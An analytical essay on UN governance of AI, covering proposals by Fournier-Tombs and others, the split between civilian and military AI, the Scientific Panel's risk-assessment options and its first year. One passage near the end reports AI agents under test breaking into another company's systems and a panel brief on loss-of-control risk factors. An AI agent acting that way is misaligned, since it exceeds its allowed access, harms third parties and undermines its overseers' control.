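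The UN's existing internal forum is the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, which UNESCO and the ITU co-chair. Fournier-Tombs and her co-authors would like a stronger mechanism, modelled on humanitarian aid. In a major emergency, the UN divides the work into "clusters", each with a lead agency, and a separate office coordinates the whole response. The World Health Organization (WHO) leads on health, for example, and the World Food Programme on logistics. For AI, the WHO might lead on medical systems and UNICEF on systems that children use, since each already works in that area.

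The arrangement would clarify who is responsible for many uses of AI, but a general-purpose model still wouldn't fit within any one agency's remit. The humanitarian coordinator also can't give orders to the World Health Organization, which has its own governing body. Agencies have a practical reason to cooperate in emergencies because the UN raises much of the money through joint appeals. An AI coordinator would probably need a similar incentive, and the proposal doesn't include one.

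They would also coordinate with forums outside the UN, such as the Global Partnership on AI. Fournier-Tombs wrote about the most powerful of these, the G7, in a September 2024 article for the Canadian magazine Policy Options. The G7's 2023 Hiroshima initiative produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers, and she credited it with defining the UN's later work on AI. Her evidence is mainly that the initiative came first, which is not enough to establish that much influence. She also urged Canada to use its 2025 G7 presidency to work on monitoring AI risks and on using AI against climate change.

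The article shows that she supported a UN lead without opposing smaller groups. She saw the G7 as a place where a few capable countries could start work that others might take up, which is close to Kerry's view of the purpose of such groups. The Global Dialogue could help other countries take up that work. EJIL: Talk! describes it as a space where states can compare the approaches of the G7, the OECD and others, and perhaps make them compatible, without replacing those forums. But the first session lasted two days and had more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, and the next is not until May 2027. Delegates can identify conflicts between rules at such a meeting, but they would have to resolve them elsewhere.

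### Which AI, and whether only AI

In 2023 governments were already discussing autonomous weapons in disarmament talks, and some people proposed that a new AI body should deal only with civilian uses. Fournier-Tombs and her co-authors raise the possibility of "separate but overlapping bodies" for civilian and military AI. They also report the view that leaving out arms control would be a mistake because military AI could harm peace and human rights, but they do not settle the question.

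The UN has since separated civilian and military AI governance, with no overlap. The General Assembly's 2025 resolution on the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue limits both to "the non-military domain". Its resolution on military AI from the same session, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, excludes civilian AI. The limit on the civilian bodies seems to have become stricter during negotiations. In the opening paragraph of a June 2025 UN draft, *Terms of Reference and Modalities*, the phrase "non-military domain" described only the earlier Global Digital Compact. By August, the same paragraph applied the phrase to the new bodies and added that they "do not refer to" military AI.

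Some governments probably insisted on this as a condition for consensus, and a civilian panel is better than none. But it is hard to separate civilian from military uses of general-purpose models. The same model might help a hospital find and repair flaws in its software and help an army attack another hospital. The Scientific Panel can study only the first use. Autonomous weapons are also outside its remit, though they are among the harms listed at the start of the 2023 note's case for a UN lead.

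For civilian AI, the main question is whether to regulate all uses or only dangerous ones. Fournier-Tombs describes the European Commission's 2021 draft AI Act as one model. It would have banned a few practices, such as social scoring, and put strict conditions on eight areas of high-risk use, including education, employment and law enforcement. Low-risk systems would have faced little regulation. When the EU adopted the final Act in 2024, it added duties for developers of general-purpose models, whose risks are hard to classify by use.

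Feminist and other civil society organisations criticise the idea that a use of AI has one level of risk for everybody, arguing that a use that is high-risk for most people may pose an unacceptable risk to a marginalised group. An average error rate can hide this difference. Suppose a welfare office uses face recognition to identify claimants, and the system wrongly rejects 1 in 1,000 people from the majority but 1 in 100 from a minority that makes up a tenth of the population. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.19%, or about 1 in 500. Members of the minority face roughly five times that risk, and if they are also poorer, a missed payment does them more harm.

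Better accuracy would not always solve the problem, because a system that identifies refugees perfectly could be more dangerous to them if their persecutors obtained the data. The authors accept that any definition of "high-risk" or "forbidden" should consider how different groups experience a system, but they do not explain how. One approach would be to make developers report results separately for each affected group, then regulate the system according to the group at greatest risk. The relevant groups differ between countries, so national regulators would probably have to identify them. Even then, a ban meant to protect a group could deprive it of something useful, such as faster aid.

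The authors take a clearer position on scope. They see "many advantages" in governing digital technology as a whole rather than AI alone, and they point to the Multilateralism Board's proposal for a Global Commission on Just and Sustainable Digitalization. Governments, companies and civil society would use the commission to set priorities and coordinate policy on human rights online, data governance and internet access. It would also gather knowledge. The authors argue that rules on data and the internet will affect AI anyway, and that a broader body could prepare for new technologies such as quantum computing, molecular nanotechnology, the metaverse, and neurons grown on circuit boards.

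Ndior likes the proposal partly because a commission, unlike a full international organisation, would need statutes but no founding treaty. He also hopes that it would define standards for both governments and companies, which would be difficult for a forum without a treaty. A commission responsible for both rural internet access and the control of advanced AI might also do neither job well, because experts on the two subjects have little to discuss with each other.

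The bodies that the General Assembly created in 2025 deal only with AI. This lets them start with a narrower agenda, but if quantum computing or neural chips later need global rules, governments will have to extend those bodies' mandates or start new negotiations.

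## How a UN scientific panel could measure AI risk

The Scientific Panel has to tell governments what researchers know about AI, including how risky it is. Many people who proposed such a body had the IPCC in mind. The IPCC's experts review published research rather than doing their own. Tony Oweke explains in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that governments help define the IPCC's questions, comment on drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, while the experts assess the evidence and write the reports. A government that has approved a summary can't easily dismiss it later.

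Oweke puts an IPCC cycle at six to seven years and adds that approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. Fournier-Tombs and colleagues wanted AI assessments every year or more often, rather than every five to seven years. An AI assessment that began in 2020 on the IPCC's timetable would have come out in 2026 or 2027, based on a plan made before ChatGPT existed. One measure of AI's pace is the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI. It rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months, according to the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026).

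But a yearly report leaves much less time for review. Oweke points out that the long cycles let many people check the drafts, and that the panel's shorter briefs will get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

### From recommendation to resolution

In September 2024 the AI Advisory Body recommended an independent scientific panel that would publish an annual report, quarterly digests on how AI could help with the Sustainable Development Goals, and extra reports when new risks emerged. It also recommended a policy dialogue twice a year, where governments could share information about serious AI incidents. That same month, governments agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create a panel and a dialogue. Costa Rica and Spain then led the negotiations over the details.

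In August 2025, the UN General Assembly settled on a smaller plan that kept the annual report but let the panel decide whether to write anything else. The Global Dialogue would meet once a year for at most two days, and its list of topics does not include sharing incidents. The AI Advisory Body had hoped the panel would inform the dialogue as the IPCC informs the UN climate conferences, where governments negotiate agreements. But each Global Dialogue ends with a summary by its two co-chairs instead of a negotiated agreement.

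The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They synthesise and analyse existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and their annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For example, they could report that a common safety test misses certain dangerous abilities, but they could not tell governments to require a better one. The resolution gives them no right to demand information from companies or governments.

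### Four approaches

The resolution also left the panel to choose its own methods. Fournier-Tombs compared the options a month later in an article for the International Peace Institute's Global Observatory, *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*. She noted that a database at MIT lists about 1,600 AI risks and that regulators classify them differently. The EU sorts systems by severity of risk, while the US standards institute looks at whether the harm falls on people, organisations or ecosystems. She wanted a method that the panel could repeat every year, because governments could not otherwise tell whether their AI policies were working.

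She found four approaches in the UN's existing work on risk:

| Approach | Who collects the data | Who analyses it | Level | Existing examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global assessment | UN | UN | Global | IPCC |
| UN country assessment | UN | UN | National | The food security classification that aid agencies use to monitor famine |
| National self-assessment | National bodies | National bodies, then the UN combines the results | National and global | World Health Organization on epidemics, ICAO on aviation, IAEA on nuclear safety |
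| Shared data | UN | National bodies | National and global | World Bank's climate data portal |

The label "UN" applies loosely here, because the Scientific Panel has to rely on data that scientists around the world have already collected and published, as the IPCC does.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Countries A and B each have 10 million adults, and in each country criminals commit 20,000 frauds a year with cloned voices or other AI tools. Country A makes its banks report these frauds and trains its police to recognise them, so it records 60 per cent, or 12,000. Country B records only 5 per cent, or 1,000. That gives A 120 recorded cases per 100,000 adults and B 10, so A looks twelve times as risky because it counts better, although both countries have the same amount of fraud.

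With a global assessment, the panel would probably report that AI-enabled fraud is a growing problem and estimate its worldwide scale. Fournier-Tombs likes this approach for risks that cross borders, because it applies one method everywhere and can direct help where it is most needed. She warns that it can miss local conditions. A and B would not appear separately, so nobody would rank them, but the bad data would still affect the total. If B recorded 30 per cent of its cases the next year, its count would rise from 1,000 to 6,000 and the combined count from 13,000 to 18,000, an increase of 38 per cent even if there were no additional fraud.

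A UN country assessment would deal with the problem more directly. UN analysts could ask 10,000 adults in each country the same questions and would expect to find about 20 victims in each. Fournier-Tombs adds that this approach makes it easier to compare countries, adapts global standards to local conditions, and helps governments with little experience build their own skills. In famine monitoring, it can also trigger aid once a country passes a set threshold. She considers it expensive and bureaucratic. Surveying all 193 member states would take 1.93 million interviews, and the results would still be imprecise. By chance alone, surveys of this size could quite easily find 16 victims in one country and 24 in another, which would look like a difference of 50 per cent. Many victims would also not know whether the caller's voice was fake.

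National self-assessment costs the UN less, draws on officials' knowledge of their own country, and gives governments some responsibility for the result. But the quality varies, reports arrive late or incomplete, and the UN has to combine figures that countries produced in different ways. This approach works worst in the example, where A would report 12,000 cases and B would report 1,000. The UN could send B follow-up questions, or make both governments estimate how many cases they miss. But B's government would have little reason to look harder if a better count would make the country seem dangerous to investors.

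If the UN only shared data, it would publish both figures with notes on how each country had counted, and leave the interpretation to others. A's statisticians or any university could then correct for the difference. Fournier-Tombs mentions no drawbacks to this approach, but it has at least two. A country with poor statistics probably also lacks people to analyse them, and a newspaper could rank the two countries on the raw figures despite the notes.

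### Her recommendation and its gaps

Fournier-Tombs suggested an order in which the four approaches could be combined. If the panel wanted a report ready for a dialogue in 2026, it could begin with a global assessment and add country assessments and national self-assessments over time. The panel could leave the country work to the AI policy observatories run by the OECD and UNESCO, which could track an agreed set of measures in as many countries as possible and publish the data for anyone to use. She also asked for "backward compatibility", meaning that the panel's first report should use measures that later reports could repeat.

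This is a sensible order for a new panel with unpaid members and little time. Her request for comparable results will be harder to meet. Members of the Scientific Panel note that models now score almost perfectly on a growing number of tests, sometimes because they have memorised the answers. These tests stop distinguishing between models, but if the panel switches to a new test, it can't compare the scores with last year's. The usual remedy is to run the old and new tests side by side for a year or two, which requires planning and funding.

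Comparable figures alone would not show that a policy works. If fraud rose by 20 per cent in the year after a new law, it might have risen by 50 per cent without the law. Analysts would also need figures measured the same way in a similar country without such a law. The UN country assessments are therefore more important to Fournier-Tombs's argument than their place in the sequence suggests.

Fournier-Tombs also writes that a country without much AI adoption does not have much AI risk. This is true of some risks. For example, a biased AI welfare system can't harm people in a country whose government hasn't bought one. But criminals abroad can use AI to defraud people who never use it themselves. Members of the Scientific Panel conclude that the Global South is disproportionately vulnerable to misuse because it has less capacity to cope, citing local-language scams on East African mobile money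 platforms.

The larger gap is that the UN or a national body collects the data in all four approaches, while developers hold much of the evidence about the most advanced models. The panel's members say that government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share, and that most countries lack the expertise to assess such models. A self-assessment form could work for fraud, but most governments would have nothing to report on the risks of the newest models.

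### The panel's first year

The General Assembly had created the panel without a vote, but the United States asked for a vote on appointing its members. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, according to the UN's meeting summary, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel and the Global Dialogue "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence. According to Newsday, Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia all voted in favour.

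The vote isolated the United States, but two of the panel's 40 experts are American, the most the resolution allows for any nationality. A more serious consequence would be American companies sharing less with the panel.

The panel first met in March 2026 and chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, as its co-chairs. It published its preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings.

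The report is a global assessment, as Fournier-Tombs had expected. The members reviewed existing research in seven areas, including security, the economy, human rights and child safety. They organised their findings by subject and gave no country a risk score in their summary. They do use some national data, including a map comparing how much AI data and how many models exist in each country's main native languages. They also cite a study of American workers aged 22 to 25, which found a relative fall in employment of roughly 15 per cent in occupations exposed to AI, and contrast it with Danish data that show almost no effect. They take this as evidence that the same technology can have different results under different institutions, which is a good argument for studying countries separately.

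The report makes a mixed start on comparability. Some of its figures would be easy to update, such as the United States' 75 per cent share of computing power in the largest known AI clusters in 2025. The measures of harm are more difficult. On sexual abuse material, the members cite more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos that the Internet Watch Foundation assessed in 2025, and an estimate that people have made sexualised deepfakes of 1.2 million children in eleven countries. The first figure depends partly on how hard the foundation looked, much like Country A's fraud count, so a higher number next year would not necessarily mean more abuse.

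The members acknowledge that they can't yet say whether policies work, which is Fournier-Tombs's question. They found more than 40 types of AI governance instrument but little evidence of how effective any of them are, and they may write a brief on the subject. Their list of next steps does not include country assessments, national reporting or a fixed set of risk indicators, although they say they are ready to take on new tasks from member states.

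The Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July, five days after the report came out. According to the panel's web page for the *Preliminary Report*, its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Delegates offered little in response. The analysis in EJIL: Talk! found that they often called for some coordination but said very little about which forum should stop AI from becoming a risk to peace or security. Five days was probably too short for the report to change positions that ministries had already cleared.

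In September the panel issued its first brief between annual reports. During the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), quotes Bengio as saying that three conditions for losing control had occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The members concluded that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents, though they did not predict a severe loss of control.

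The brief makes a good case for writing more often than once a year. It also shows a limit of country assessments. One company's agents attacked another company's systems during a test, and it is not obvious which country's score an observatory would have had to raise.

### Government involvement and independence

Before the resolution, governments disagreed about how much control they should have over the panel. Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says the bloc wanted governments to have a loose role in guiding the panel's administration and a larger one in nominating its experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. He thinks a panel needs both independence and government involvement, because nobody trusts the science if governments interfere too much, and governments may ignore the results if they have no part in it.

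Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, gave governments a much stronger role. A council of 40 member states would approve the annual report, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority. It could also amend the wording, with a two-thirds vote on each change, and states that disagreed could add footnotes. The experts who drafted the report would have no direct ties to government or industry. In the full paper, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), they justify voting by arguing that the panel's work would be broader than a traditional scientific body's, and that the General Assembly already uses two-thirds majorities for its most important questions.

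If all 40 states voted, 27 could rewrite a sentence and 14 could prevent a change. No single government could hold up the report, as it could under consensus, but 27 governments could overrule the scientists on a matter of fact. Morse and her co-authors reduce this problem somewhat by having the working groups publish their own drafts first, so readers could see what the council had changed. A government that wanted to play down a risk could still do so if it found enough allies.

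Governments rejected this model. The panel has no council of states, and its members had full discretion over what went into the preliminary report. Governments could have had a milder role, as they did in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. For that report, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser, but the experts decided on the content. The two reports are not fully independent, because they share a chair, Bengio, and the panel's members cite the earlier report for several of their main points.

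Governments were kept out of the drafting, but doubts about the panel's independence remain. Oweke notes that four of the 40 experts have their main jobs at large American technology companies. Ukraine abstained in February because it believed Russia's nominee had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Governments had also wanted to limit the UN's influence and, by Oweke's account, did not want its technology office to run the secretariat, but that office now coordinates it. Three staff members from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting, though they answer to the panel on content.

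The resolution requires panel members to disclose conflicts of interest but does not require anyone to publish the disclosures. It also sets no rules for how the panel should work, whereas the IPCC's member governments set that body's rules. Britain asked the new panel members to agree on and publish their procedures. An article in Tech Policy Press, *UN Scientific Panel on AI’s Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, compares the disclosure rules of other bodies. The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's declaration in a searchable database, while an IPCC committee reviews declarations in confidence. The article favours itemised public declarations, which would cost little to publish and would help readers judge ties to both companies and governments.

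Even a fully independent panel would have to make choices that some people consider political. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to the report's definition of AI, which describes systems that perceive, learn and act but does not mention the people who build them. He fears that policies based on it will let developers avoid responsibility. The definition is open to that criticism, but the panel's members also write that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release.

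In her article, Fournier-Tombs does not take a side in the dispute over who should control the panel. She asks only that it stay neutral on which policies governments should adopt. Her recommendation still matters to the dispute. Governments have little influence over the evidence in a global assessment of published research, but if the panel later relies on national self-assessments, each government will decide what to count and report. Country B could then make its fraud problem look small without a vote on the panel's text.
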